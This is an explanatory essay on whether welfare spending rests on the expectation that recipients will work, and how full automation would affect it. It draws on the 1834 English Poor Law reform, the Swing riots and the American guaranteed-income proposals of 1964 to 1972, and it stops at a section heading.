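# Welfare spending, the expectation of future work, and full automation

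## The argument that welfare depends on expected work

Welfare spending is public spending that gives people income or services, such as pensions, health care and family benefits. Much of it goes to people who have no paid work when they receive it: children, students, pensioners, disabled people, the unemployed, and people who look after relatives without pay. Workers' taxes pay for much of this spending, so governments have long had to explain why this is fair, or at least sensible.

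One common explanation for welfare spending is that recipients will later work. Ministers call schools and child benefits an investment, because an educated child will later earn more and pay more tax. Defending a programme by the earnings, taxes or savings it should bring later is the *investment framing* of welfare. The same idea appears in the conditions placed on adults without a job, who keep their benefits only while they look for work or train for it.

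In the mid-2020s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argued that this explanation would fail under *full automation*, in which machines can do all economically valuable work more cheaply than people can. Children would no longer have careers to prepare for, and unemployed people would have no jobs to look for.

### The argument in four steps

1. Governments defend much of their spending on people without paid work by pointing to the work those people will do later.
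2. That defence helps to keep the spending in place.
3. Under full automation, nobody can expect a recipient to work later.
4. Support for the spending therefore weakens.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a form of this argument on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that once machines do most productive work, investors will ask why money should go into universities and other ways of developing human ability when machines offer a higher return. In his account, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," and Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

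In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago builds on an essay by Rudolf Laine and argues that powerful organisations have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in a return, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Automation removes the return. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, much as some states are funded by oil, gains nothing by preparing people for jobs or supporting them between jobs, so Drago expects it to stop paying for either. He grants the common objection that parents may well still want human teachers, but argues that the incentive to fund schools will disappear.

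Others deny step 4. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that rich countries already know how to support people who are not working. They use unemployment benefits, child allowances, free schooling and public health care, and a technology that raises output makes all of these easier to afford. This is a good answer to the worry that the money would run out, but step 4 is about willingness to pay. The magazine's editor, introducing the essay, wrote that whether the country will use these tools is "another matter entirely".

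Step 2 also deserves more doubt than it usually gets. A minister may call nursery places an investment because the phrase appeals to the finance ministry, while voters support the places because they care about children. If so, the places would lose little support if ministers could no longer call them an investment. Step 1 applies to only part of the budget, since governments mostly justify pensions by the work people have already done and disability benefits by need.

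### Whose support?

Step 4 leaves open whose support weakens. It can be a claim about public opinion, the incentives of states and elites, or what people are owed, and its advocates do not always distinguish between these.

The argument from public opinion is that voters are more willing to help people they expect to give something back, and that they would lose patience once it was plain that nobody would. Bruenig cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic research firm, in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs and only 17% favoured direct income support. This partly fits the claim, but the people polled live in an economy where creating jobs is a real option, and under full automation it would not be. There would also be few working taxpayers left to resent the people they support, which should weaken at least one common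 complaint about welfare.

**Incentives.** Drago and Duvenaud mostly have this version in mind. It concerns what governments and elites have reason to do, whatever the public feels. Duvenaud supports it with a historical example he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began to educate its ordinary subjects in the 1700s because armies of musketeers, who needed some schooling, were beating armies of knights and poorly armed peasants. The elites disliked the change but made it under military pressure. Duvenaud reasons that if competition between states gave people schools and rights, it could also take them away. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that legislators should pass it while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

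Wiblin was not convinced that the pressure would be strong enough. If machines replaced every British worker tomorrow, he said, it is not obvious that Britain would start to become an autocracy, because people would still have wealth, political habits and a strong interest in defending their rights. At a workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another researcher replied with a game-theory model in which two rival powers reach a stable arrangement and keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud presents the outcome as a danger rather than a certainty. He also worries that people who live on transfers would have to fight one another over shares.

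**Entitlement.** The last version of the argument concerns what people are owed. A claim to support that rests on a person's future work lapses if she will never work, but a claim that rests on need, citizenship or past contributions survives. Spending figures can't settle which kind of claim people have, because a government may neglect people whose claim is valid. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs use welfare economics to ask how a society should share out work and income as machines push wages down. They conclude that society should phase work out, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, since those people give up least by stopping. Welfare systems that push low-productivity people into work do the opposite.

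### Who has no paid job now

People without paid work are a large part of the population, not a small minority supported by everyone else. The table gives the count for the United States in October 2026 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It covers civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes.

| Group | Millions |
|---|---|
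| Employed | 163.6 |
| Unemployed (available and looking for work) | 7.1 |
| Outside the labour force, but want a job | 6.0 |
| Outside the labour force, and do not want a job | 99.0 |
| **All without a job** | **112.1** |

About 41% of this population therefore had no job. The survey leaves out the country's more than 60 million children under 16. With children included, more Americans lack a job than have one.

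The 105 million people outside the labour force are there for different reasons. In an annual supplement, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people who did not work in the previous year for their main reason and sorts the answers into six categories: retired, ill or disabled, taking care of home or family, at school, could not find work, and other. Retirement is the most common. Disabled people are much less likely to have a job. In 2025, 22.8% of them were in work, compared with 65.2% of everyone else, according to the Bureau's *People with a Disability* (2026).

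These figures help Bruenig's case, since it is already normal for most people in a society to have no job. But they do not settle it, because nearly all of today's non-workers have worked, will work, or live with somebody who does, and the argument about full automation depends on this connection to work.

### Why contributors are hard to pick out

Several features of present-day life blur the line between people who pay in and people who draw out.

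Most importantly, people move in and out of work over their lives. Children become workers and workers become pensioners, so many of the people not working at any given moment are past or future workers. People also fall out of work in mid-career. Bruenig notes that Americans move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Most of these spells are short. Of the 7.1 million people unemployed in October 2026, more than half had been looking for work for less than 15 weeks. A worker who pays for unemployment benefits may soon need them herself, which gives her a reason to support them even if she doesn't care about strangers.

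The official definition of employment covers only some unpaid work. It includes a person who works 15 hours a week without pay in the family shop, but not one who spends 60 hours a week nursing a parent with dementia.

Finally, people without jobs pay taxes. They pay sales taxes or value added tax (VAT) when they shop, and many pensioners also pay income tax. In Britain the average person aged 80 or over pays nearly £10,000 a year in taxes.

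Full automation would remove much of this ambiguity. Nobody would be between jobs, and anyone living on a state payment would pay VAT out of that payment. Unpaid care might still be valuable to the person receiving it, but it would no longer keep anyone from taking a job.

### A worked example

The usual way to measure this is a person's *net fiscal contribution*, the taxes she pays minus the public money spent on her, in one year or over a lifetime. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountants' institute, gives average British taxes and public spending per person in five age bands, based on estimates by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster. For each age, the table below uses the figures for the band that contains it. The lifetime row adds up 20 years in each of the first four bands, for a person who dies at 80.

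| Age | Taxes | Spending | Net contribution | Net if all her taxes vanish with wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1,320 | £22,000 | −£20,680 | −£22,000 |
| 40 | £38,060 | £15,065 | +£22,995 | −£15,065 |
| 75 | £19,820 | £26,675 | −£6,855 | −£26,675 |
| Lifetime, to 80 | £1,681,700 | £1,550,800 | +£130,900 | −£1,550,800 |

The fourth column illustrates the investment framing. Childhood costs the state about £414,000, and the 40 years from 20 to 59 bring in about £682,000, which covers that cost and leaves something for old age. When the Office for Budget Responsibility (2025) modelled a typical migrant who arrives at 25, it left out education spending because another country had already paid for the schooling.

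The lifetime surplus is fragile, however. After 80, the average person costs £37,085 a year more than she pays, so her surplus runs out at about 83 and a half, and if she lives to 85 she ends with a deficit of £54,525. Whether there is a surplus also depends on which spending is counted. The figures include £7,715 a year for each person, even babies, for spending that has little to do with age, such as defence and transport. Without it, the same life to 85 ends with a surplus of about £600,000. The calculation also holds today's taxes and spending fixed for 85 years and ignores interest. It is useful for illustrating the method, but much less so for judging any actual person.

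The last column sets wages at zero. It shows the limiting case of a person who owns nothing and whose taxes all depended, directly or indirectly, on somebody's wage. She is now a net cost at every age, including 40, and paying her an income does not change this. If the state gives the 40-year-old £15,000 a year to live on and £2,000 of it comes back as VAT, her net contribution falls further, to −£28,065.

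Real people would fall somewhere between the two columns, because some own houses, shares or private pensions and would go on paying tax on them. But it takes very little to tip the balance. The life to 80 turns negative once about 8% of its taxes disappear, and the taxes most exposed to wages are far larger than that. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects income tax and National Insurance, the British payroll contribution, at about 18½% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Total spending before debt interest comes to 40%. (Some income tax falls on pensions and rents, so the part at risk is smaller than 18½%, though still very large.)

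If machines produce more than workers did and the state can tax the machines' owners, it can still pay for everything in the table. But most people would no longer pay their own way across a lifetime.

### What happens to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which machines can do every kind of useful work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Wages in this model do not fall to zero.

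Take a worker whose job a machine could do with a certain amount of computing power. By doing the job herself, she frees that computing power for other uses, and this saving is what her work is worth to an employer. Nobody will pay her more, because the machine is available at that price, and competition among employers stops them from paying her less. In symbols, her wage settles at

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace her and A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. If she has several skills, C refers to the one that is hardest to replace. Some jobs may stay in human hands for good, in hospitality or live performance for instance, because automating them is not worth the computing power. Even there, the cost of automation sets a ceiling on pay.

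The wage therefore stays above zero but no longer grows with the economy. Labour's share of national income depends on the computing power needed to replace all human workers, as a fraction of total human and machine computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, eight billion people perform about 8 × 10²⁷, roughly eight million times the capacity Restrepo gives for all of today's computers. But he also cites an estimate that machine capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share would then be effectively zero, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power.

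Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as they were before automation. Workers could always withdraw as a group into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least as much in total in the new economy. He acknowledges that the proof assumes only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone needs land or energy that the machine economy also uses, the proof fails, though he expects the damage to be limited.

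Duvenaud and Wiblin are more pessimistic for a different reason. Wiblin expects that machines will eventually do everything for less than it costs to feed a person, so a wage low enough to compete with them would not cover a worker's food. Duvenaud adds that employing people is a burden apart from their wages, since employers would not hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Restrepo's model leaves out this burden, which might matter more than the wage under full automation.

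Step 3 therefore needs a small correction. Some people might still have jobs, perhaps even decent ones, but no finance ministry could count on their taxes to repay what it had spent on them. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the automated economy, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of its workers stopped working.

Restrepo finds that wages during the transition to full automation depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is what the software can do, workers can lose much of their pay abruptly when it becomes able to do the last task that only they could perform.

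In late 2026 the United States was far from either outcome. AI systems could already do a good deal of office and software work, yet the share of adults with jobs had barely changed since January. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

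## The English Poor Law reform of 1834

In the 1820s, many farming parishes in southern England ran short of work every winter. Parish officials had to decide what to pay fit men who had worked all summer and would have no work until spring. In 1834 Parliament decided to make public aid so unpleasant that nobody who had a job available would ask for it. Historians have since checked much of the evidence behind that decision.

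### How the old law sorted the poor

English law had long treated poor people differently depending on whether they could work. *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, written mostly by the economist Nassau Senior and the social reformer Edwin Chadwick for a Royal Commission, summarises the early statutes. Under an act of 1531, magistrates assigned the "impotent" poor, who could not work, a district where they could beg. Able-bodied beggars were whipped and had to go home and find work. From 1536 each parish had to collect alms for the impotent and keep "sturdy vagabonds" at continual labour.

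Under the law of 1601, which lasted until 1834, parish overseers raised a local tax called the poor rate. They used it to support people unable to work and to provide work for able-bodied people who had no trade. In practice, overseers had to deal with people who could not work, people who could work but had no job, and people who, in the overseers' opinion, refused to work. The last two groups were hard to tell apart, and the usual test was to offer them work.

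By the 1830s parishes seldom put the poor to work. They spent just over £7 million on poor relief in the year to March 1832, and only about 5% of that was payment for work.

### Wages topped up to the price of bread

In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, the magistrates of Berkshire met at an inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury, and agreed a minimum income for farm labourers. If a family earned less, the parish would make up the difference from the poor rate. Berkshire Record Office's *The Speenhamland System 1795* (2011) describes it as one of many similar systems in England, but "Speenhamland" became the name for all of them.

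The minimum depended on the size of the family and the price of bread. A magistrate named Russell told the Commission how the calculation worked in the parish of Swallowfield. Each week a family was entitled to the price of two loaves for the husband, one for the wife and one for each child. A couple with six children was entitled to the price of nine loaves, which was 13s. 6d. when a loaf cost 1s. 6d. (one shilling and sixpence, with 12 pence to the shilling). The table applies this rule to different earnings. In the last row, the price of a loaf rises to 2s.

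| Family's earnings | Price of a loaf | Minimum income | Parish pays | Family ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12s. | 1s. 6d. | 13s. 6d. | 1s. 6d. | 13s. 6d. |
| 9s. | 1s. 6d. | 13s. 6d. | 4s. 6d. | 13s. 6d. |
| 12s. | 2s. | 18s. | 6s. | 18s. |

The first two rows show why the system alarmed economists. A man who earns 12s. is no better off than one who earns 9s., so he has little reason to work harder. A farmer can also cut the man's wages from 12s. to 9s. without making him poorer, because the parish pays the difference.

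Some parishes protected the incentive to work, though this cost the ratepayers more. In winter, Swallowfield counted the husband's earnings as 9s. whatever he actually earned, so a man on 12s. still got 4s. 6d. and took home 16s. 6d. The overseer at Thaxted in Essex did much the same, explaining that it was so "that industry may not be discouraged".

### The Commission's case and its remedy

Senior and Chadwick argued that whenever paupers lived better than independent labourers, the labourers worked less steadily, their wages fell and they had a strong incentive to become paupers. They reported that in Eastbourne a labourer earned about 12s. a week for hard work, while the parish paid as much as 16s. for work that was largely a pretence. In Burnash, they wrote, the overseers auctioned off unemployed men for 2d. or 3d. a day and paid the rest of their keep, so farmers dismissed their regular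 workers and hired them back at auction.

The Commission was much less worried about the old and the sick. Their allowances were moderate even in the most wasteful parishes. Senior and Chadwick thought this was because farmers could not profit from people who were unable to work.

The commissioners wanted to keep relief for the able-bodied but restrict it to the "indigent", people who could not work or could not get a living by working, and refuse it to the merely poor, who could earn a bare living. It was hard to tell the two groups apart. An overseer in Southwark, whose parish supported more than 2,000 people in their own homes, told the Commission that he would need one man to watch every twenty of them. William Weale, an overseer in Lambeth, had concluded that the only reliable test was to make a pauper's life harder than that of the lowest-paid honest labourer.

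The Commission adopted this principle and called it *less eligibility*, where "eligible" meant desirable. The workhouse put it into practice. Instead of investigating an applicant, officials would offer him a place in an institution with strict rules and compulsory work. If he accepted, they would conclude that he was destitute, since anyone with another way to live would presumably refuse. Modern work requirements for benefits share the idea that attaching a condition to aid can reveal who needs it.

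The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 followed the Commission's recommendations, including an end to wage supplements and to relief for the able-bodied outside the workhouse. Officials considered children blameless and so exempted them from less eligibility, according to The Peel Web, a history site. They gave the children schooling and then found them apprenticeships or other work.

The weakness of the workhouse test is that officials do not learn whether a man who refuses to enter has a job or goes hungry. Green, Mesevage, Mooney and colleagues (2026), in *The new poor law and the health of the population*, estimate that the spending cuts after 1834 raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8–10% and shortened rural life expectancy by 2–4%. They connect this to the loss of child allowances for larger families. So although the reformers thought children blameless, children seem to have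 suffered much of the harm. University of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* (2025) reports a study by Eric Melander and Martina Miotto in which crime later increased greatly in the counties with the deepest cuts.

### Did relief cause low wages?

For more than a century, most historians accepted the Commission's account. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law*, Blaug (1963) described the verdict as unanimous and disputed it. He found no evidence that the old law had made farm workers less efficient or lowered their wages. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), he described relief as a way of coping with unemployment and very low wages in a lagging part of the economy.

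Much of the dispute concerns the Commission's questionnaires. It sent out 53 questions and received so many replies that it struggled to print them. Senior and Chadwick admitted that perhaps half the replies had no value, but published them all so that nobody could accuse them of choosing selectively. They argued that with thousands of witnesses, individual errors and prejudices would tend to cancel out.

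The report's errors probably pointed in the same direction, so they would not have cancelled out. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) notes that most of the stories in the report came from parish officials, mainly clergymen, and that investigators rarely questioned anyone who received relief. The theory also came before the evidence, since Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that poor relief destroyed the will to work and made poverty worse, and the Commissioners had read him.

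Block and Somers then ask whether the economic record fits the Commission's story, and find that it mostly does not.

- Few parishes used a bread scale continuously. A study of 16 parishes in Berkshire, the home of Speenhamland, found none that used one for the whole period to 1834.
- During the wartime famines, spending on relief rose with the price of wheat and fell almost as soon as the price did. The Commission had claimed that generous allowances only made people demand more.
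- English wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working on farms grew by only about 8%. That is hard to square with a collapse in effort.
- Farm wages fell steeply after the Napoleonic Wars but rose a little between 1824 and 1834, when supplements were still common.

Block and Somers conclude that relief was mainly a response to lost income. Cottage industries in the south were dying, enclosure had taken away the common land where families kept animals, and farmers needed fewer men in winter. The figures are strong evidence against a general collapse but too coarse to rule out smaller effects in particular parishes, and Block and Somers acknowledge that the data on farm productivity are sketchy.

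Blaug's critics did not show that the Commission's evidence was sound. Taylor (1969), in *The Mythology of the Old Poor Law*, called Blaug's demolition of it a notable achievement, though he warned against accepting the rest of Blaug's case in full. Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, later tested the reformers' claims using the fact that the reform affected some parishes much more than others. Landowners paid most of the cost of relief, so if relief had also damaged farming, cutting it by £1 should have raised land rents by much more than £1. They found no sign of the damage that the reformers had alleged.

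### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The threshing machine was one reason for the lack of winter work. Labourers had always spent months threshing wheat by hand, beating it to separate the grain from the husks, and this brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines. The "Captain Swing" riots, named after the fictitious leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters, spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other violence.

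Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for farm sales and manufacturers' advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those recorded in official farming surveys, and matched these locations to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

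They also report winter unemployment of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their summary table gives average winter unemployment as 12.8%, so these two figures probably measure how far winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used soil type as a factor that influenced machine purchases but had no other connection with riots. Early machines were only profitable for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots in 1830. Before then, soil type made no difference to unrest.

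By this method, each extra threshing machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those appear in the newspaper advertisements. Even so, 6.5 is very large when the average parish had 0.3 riots, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Wheat districts also had more seasonal work, so soil may have influenced the riots in ways unrelated to the machines. The evidence against this is that soil and riots were not linked before 1830, although farmers were already growing wheat on the lighter soils.

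The finding most relevant to the argument about automation is that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer a manufacturing town as in the more distant half. Labourers who could leave for a factory were less likely to riot. This comparison uses the simpler method, so it is only suggestive.

The authorities responded to the Swing riots with both generosity and harshness. Russell reported that Swallowfield adopted its more generous winter calculation in a panic over fires. But a special court sentenced 252 people to death, and Block and Somers argue that the disorder turned the propertied classes against the old Poor Law. Drago may be right that the powerful look after ordinary people partly because they fear revolt, but the riots show that this fear can also produce a harsher system.

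### What parishes did when there was no work

A test of willingness to work can separate the willing from the unwilling only if there is work to refuse. In Urchfont, a Wiltshire parish of 1,340 people, more than 50 men had no job for 45 weeks of the year. The parish paid them 3s. a week each and asked no questions. In Deddington, about 60 men gathered under a shed every winter morning in case a farmer wanted to hire them. Anyone still there at the end of the day received a day's wage less 2d.

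Other parishes invented work. Senior and Chadwick thought that any parish could provide some, "were it merely to dig holes and fill them again". Some overseers shut men in a gravel pit or made them sit in one spot all day. These conditions could show that a man would put up with boredom for money, but not whether he would have taken a real job.

Make-work could also do harm. In Rotherfield, Sussex, 120 men were unemployed in the winter of 1831–32, and the parish offered them work at the same pay as the farmers. Men then left the farmers because the parish work was easier. The parish next placed men on farms and paid part of their wages, and farmers dismissed their own workers to hire the subsidised men. The Commission was right about the incentives in schemes like these, but its claim that these incentives were the reason so many men had no work had much weaker support.

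In the short term, the authorities could not apply the 1834 principles at all in the industrial districts of the north and midlands. As early as 1837 they had to allow relief outside the workhouse in Nottingham, where the new workhouse building coincided with a severe slump, according to The Peel Web.

Farmers paid for winter relief partly because they needed the men back for the harvest. Block and Somers, drawing on the historian George Boyer, explain that without relief many labourers would have moved to the towns for good. This supports the argument that welfare depends on expected work, because the people who paid for the relief expected to need the recipients within months. Under full automation, farmers would not need labourers for the harvest and would lose this reason to pay.

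Less eligibility sets relief below the lowest wage, so if machines pushed wages down, relief would have to fall too, however cheap food and housing became. The Speenhamland scale avoided this problem by tying relief to the price of bread. The Commission's own definition of indigence would also work better under full automation than less eligibility. It included anyone "unable to obtain, in return for his labour, the means of subsistence", which could then describe almost everyone who did not own property.

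## The American guaranteed-income proposals of 1964 to 1972

English farmers helped to pay for idle labourers through the winter because they would need them at harvest. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American scientists, writers, union officials and activists, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about workers it believed nobody would need again. It argued that computers were taking over production, so the government should guarantee everyone an income whether or not they worked. By 1972 the House of Representatives had twice passed a bill to pay poor families a minimum income. But President Richard Nixon had presented the bill as a way to get people into jobs, and it never passed the Senate.

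### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The 26 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student activist Tom Hayden, and Michael Harrington, author of a famous book on American poverty. The three revolutions they described were in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum concerns cybernation.

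The Ad Hoc Committee began with the fact that an industrial economy distributes most of its income through jobs. It argued that as machines take over production, the people they displace fall back on unemployment insurance and relief and can afford very little, so factories stand idle for lack of customers while millions of people go without. On this view, tying income to jobs was holding back production as well as keeping people poor. The signers wrote that "wealth produced by machines rather than by men is still wealth", and wanted the government to promise every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right" in place of the existing patchwork of benefits.

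The signers drew their evidence from the slack economy of the early 1960s. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, and unemployment had not fallen below 5.5%. About 30% of Black teenagers who wanted work could not find it. The signers thought the official count of 4 million unemployed missed at least 4 million more, because it left out people who had given up looking. They calculated that private industry had created, through its own efforts, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

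Too little spending by people and governments would explain these figures equally well. The signers knew this argument and replied that national output already had to rise by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from growing, and that the task would get harder each year.

Even so, much of their programme was meant to create jobs. For the transition they proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, building as many as a million cheap homes a year, and funding public works that would employ 150,000 to 200,000 people for every $1 billion spent. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that these measures belonged to the old economy of scarcity.

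Johnson had started his War on Poverty that January from nearly the opposite premise. In his State of the Union address he said that $1,000 spent on an unemployable young person could return $40,000 or more over that person's lifetime. When he signed the Economic Opportunity Act in August, which paid for job training among other things, he said the days of the dole were numbered. This investment framing assumed that the economy would have jobs for the people trained.

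### The National Commission's reply

Congress, worried about automation, ordered an inquiry by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Unemployment was then about 5.0%, and had fallen to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, 1966) rejected the view that the country was close to a glut that would make paid work obsolete.

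Their case rested on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also grows, output must grow by the sum of the two to keep everyone employed, minus a little if people work shorter hours. The Commission put productivity growth at 2.8% a year for the whole economy, expected the labour force to grow by 1.9%, and observed that hours were falling by 0.3% or slightly more. Then

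required growth in output = 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4% a year

Output had grown by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment had risen. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% although technology was advancing as fast as before. The Commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", that weak demand had caused the high unemployment, and that tax cuts and public spending could cure it.

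The Commission forecast that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964, if the government kept unemployment down to 3%. It expected the number of professional and technical workers to rise by 54% and the number of farm workers to fall by more than 900,000. About 86 million Americans had jobs in 1975, despite a deep recession. The Commission was right about those ten years, unlike the Ad Hoc Committee.

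The Commission's reasoning does not apply to full automation, because extra spending creates jobs only if firms need people to produce the extra goods. Fully automated firms would buy more machines instead. The chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out that Congress had asked only about the coming decade.

### An income floor for people who could not work

The National Commission rejected the fear of mass unemployment but still recommended an income floor. It wanted the government to sort people by their job prospects. Strong demand would provide jobs for most workers. The government would act as employer of last resort for people whom employers passed over even in good times, beginning with 500,000 public jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. The floor was for people who "cannot or should not participate in the job economy", such as those too old or too ill to work and families without a breadwinner.

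For this last group the Commission asked Congress to study a *negative income tax*. The Commission thought it odd that a family of five paid no income tax whether its income was $500 or $3,500. A negative income tax extends the tax scale below zero, so the poorest families receive money from the tax office, and the payment shrinks gradually as they earn more. The existing welfare programmes generally took away a dollar of benefit for each dollar earned, as the bread scale had done at Speenhamland.

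The Commission did not say how high the floor should be. It cited proposals that would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, and estimated that closing half the gap between poor families' incomes and the poverty line would cost $5–8 billion. It justified the floor by arguing that the country could now afford a decent standard of living for all its citizens. That argument would hold at least as well under full automation, but the Commission was thinking of a minority. It expected nearly everyone to earn a living, and thought self-respect could hardly come any other way.

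The same report plainly described spending on schooling and training as an investment. The Commission calculated that the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, had already recovered its cost through taxes on their higher incomes.

Congress moved towards promoting work rather than guaranteeing an income. In January 1968 Johnson signed amendments that introduced work requirements and incentives for poor mothers on welfare. *No Unnecessary Burden*, a history of taxpayers and welfare politics, calls the amendments the first step towards a new consensus on reform. A thousand welfare activists had marched against the proposal, with little effect.

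### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

The main cash programme for poor families was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which mostly supported single mothers. Each state set its own rates, and the average payment for a family of four ranged from $39 to $263 a month. In most states a family could not claim if the father lived at home, and a father who worked full time could not get help in any state, however little he earned.

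Nixon (1969), in *Special Message to the Congress on Reform of the Nation's Welfare System*, proposed to replace AFDC with a federal minimum for all poor families with children, whether or not the parents worked. A family of four with no earnings would receive $1,600 a year, worth very roughly $14,000 in 2026 and less than half the official poverty line at the time. It could earn $720 a year without losing anything, to cover the costs of going to work. Above that, each extra dollar of earnings would reduce the payment by 50 cents:

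payment = $1,600 − ½ × (earnings − $720)

A father of two who earns $2,000 a year exceeds the $720 allowance by $1,280. His family's payment is $1,600 minus half of that excess ($640), or $960, which brings its income to $2,960. Nixon's schedule gave these results for other earnings.

| Earnings | Federal payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | $1,460 | $2,460 |
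| $2,000 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,000 | $460 | $3,460 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The payment runs out at earnings of $3,920. Up to that point the family is always better off earning more, though it keeps only half of the extra earnings. The 30 states that already paid more than $1,600 would have to top up the federal payment to their existing levels.

Adults who could work would have to register for a job or training and accept any suitable offer within reach. Mothers of children below school age would be exempt. A man who refused would lose his own share of the payment, but his wife and children would keep theirs, which made the requirement milder than the English workhouse test.

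The clause would also have no force under full automation, because it applied only where suitable jobs or training existed. Without them, every family with no other income would receive the full $1,600. The payment rules could have worked unchanged in an economy without human labour, but Nixon's reasons for them would no longer have applied. He called the plan's first-year cost of $4 billion an "initial investment" that would "yield future returns to the Nation", by which he meant fewer people on welfare and more in work.

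In his televised *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs* (1969), Nixon insisted that he was not offering a guaranteed income, which he said "establishes a right without any responsibilities". His plan, he said, recognised a need and imposed a duty. The main difference was the work requirement, since both would give money to a penniless family.

### Where "workfare" came from

Nixon summed up his plan by saying that America needed "not more welfare but more 'workfare'". Rieger's *Workfare and the reinvention of the social in America and Britain* (2019) traces the word to Charles Evers, a Black civil rights organiser who ran for Congress in Mississippi in 1968. Evers believed that people should work for what they got, and that welfare should go only to those who could not work or for whom nobody could find a job. He promised to find work for a one-legged man who said he would take a job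 he could handle. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire said that he had not known of Evers's phrase when he used the word.

Evers and the Ad Hoc Committee disagreed about how to respond to machines pushing Black Americans out of the economy. The committee thought it cruel to promise them jobs. Evers, like the marchers who went to Washington in 1963 for "Jobs and Freedom", thought people were asking for jobs.

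"Workfare" soon came to mean compulsory work. Nixon's plan would have given most of the new money to people already in low-paid jobs, but the states that took up the idea required recipients to work for their benefits or lose them. From 1971 to 1975, as governor of California, Ronald Reagan ran a scheme that required recipients to take public jobs, such as clearing roads, for no extra pay. It placed only 9,600 people. In New York, work rules had led to jobs for just 8% of the state's million recipients by 1973, which officials blamed on a lack of jobs and skills.

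### Two votes in the House

The House passed the plan in 1970 by a margin of 88 votes, according to Remapping Debate's *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*. The Senate Finance Committee rejected it. The administration tried again with a revised bill, H.R. 1, which the House passed in June 1971.

That December Congress enacted the plan's work rules separately. AFDC recipients now had to register for work or training, but they did not get the national minimum that Nixon had proposed alongside the rules. Nixon called this a step in the right direction but complained that it was still "part of the patchwork approach". The Finance Committee then rejected the income plan a second time. According to the historian Michelmore, the administration had disowned the plan by the end of 1972.

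### The negative income tax experiments

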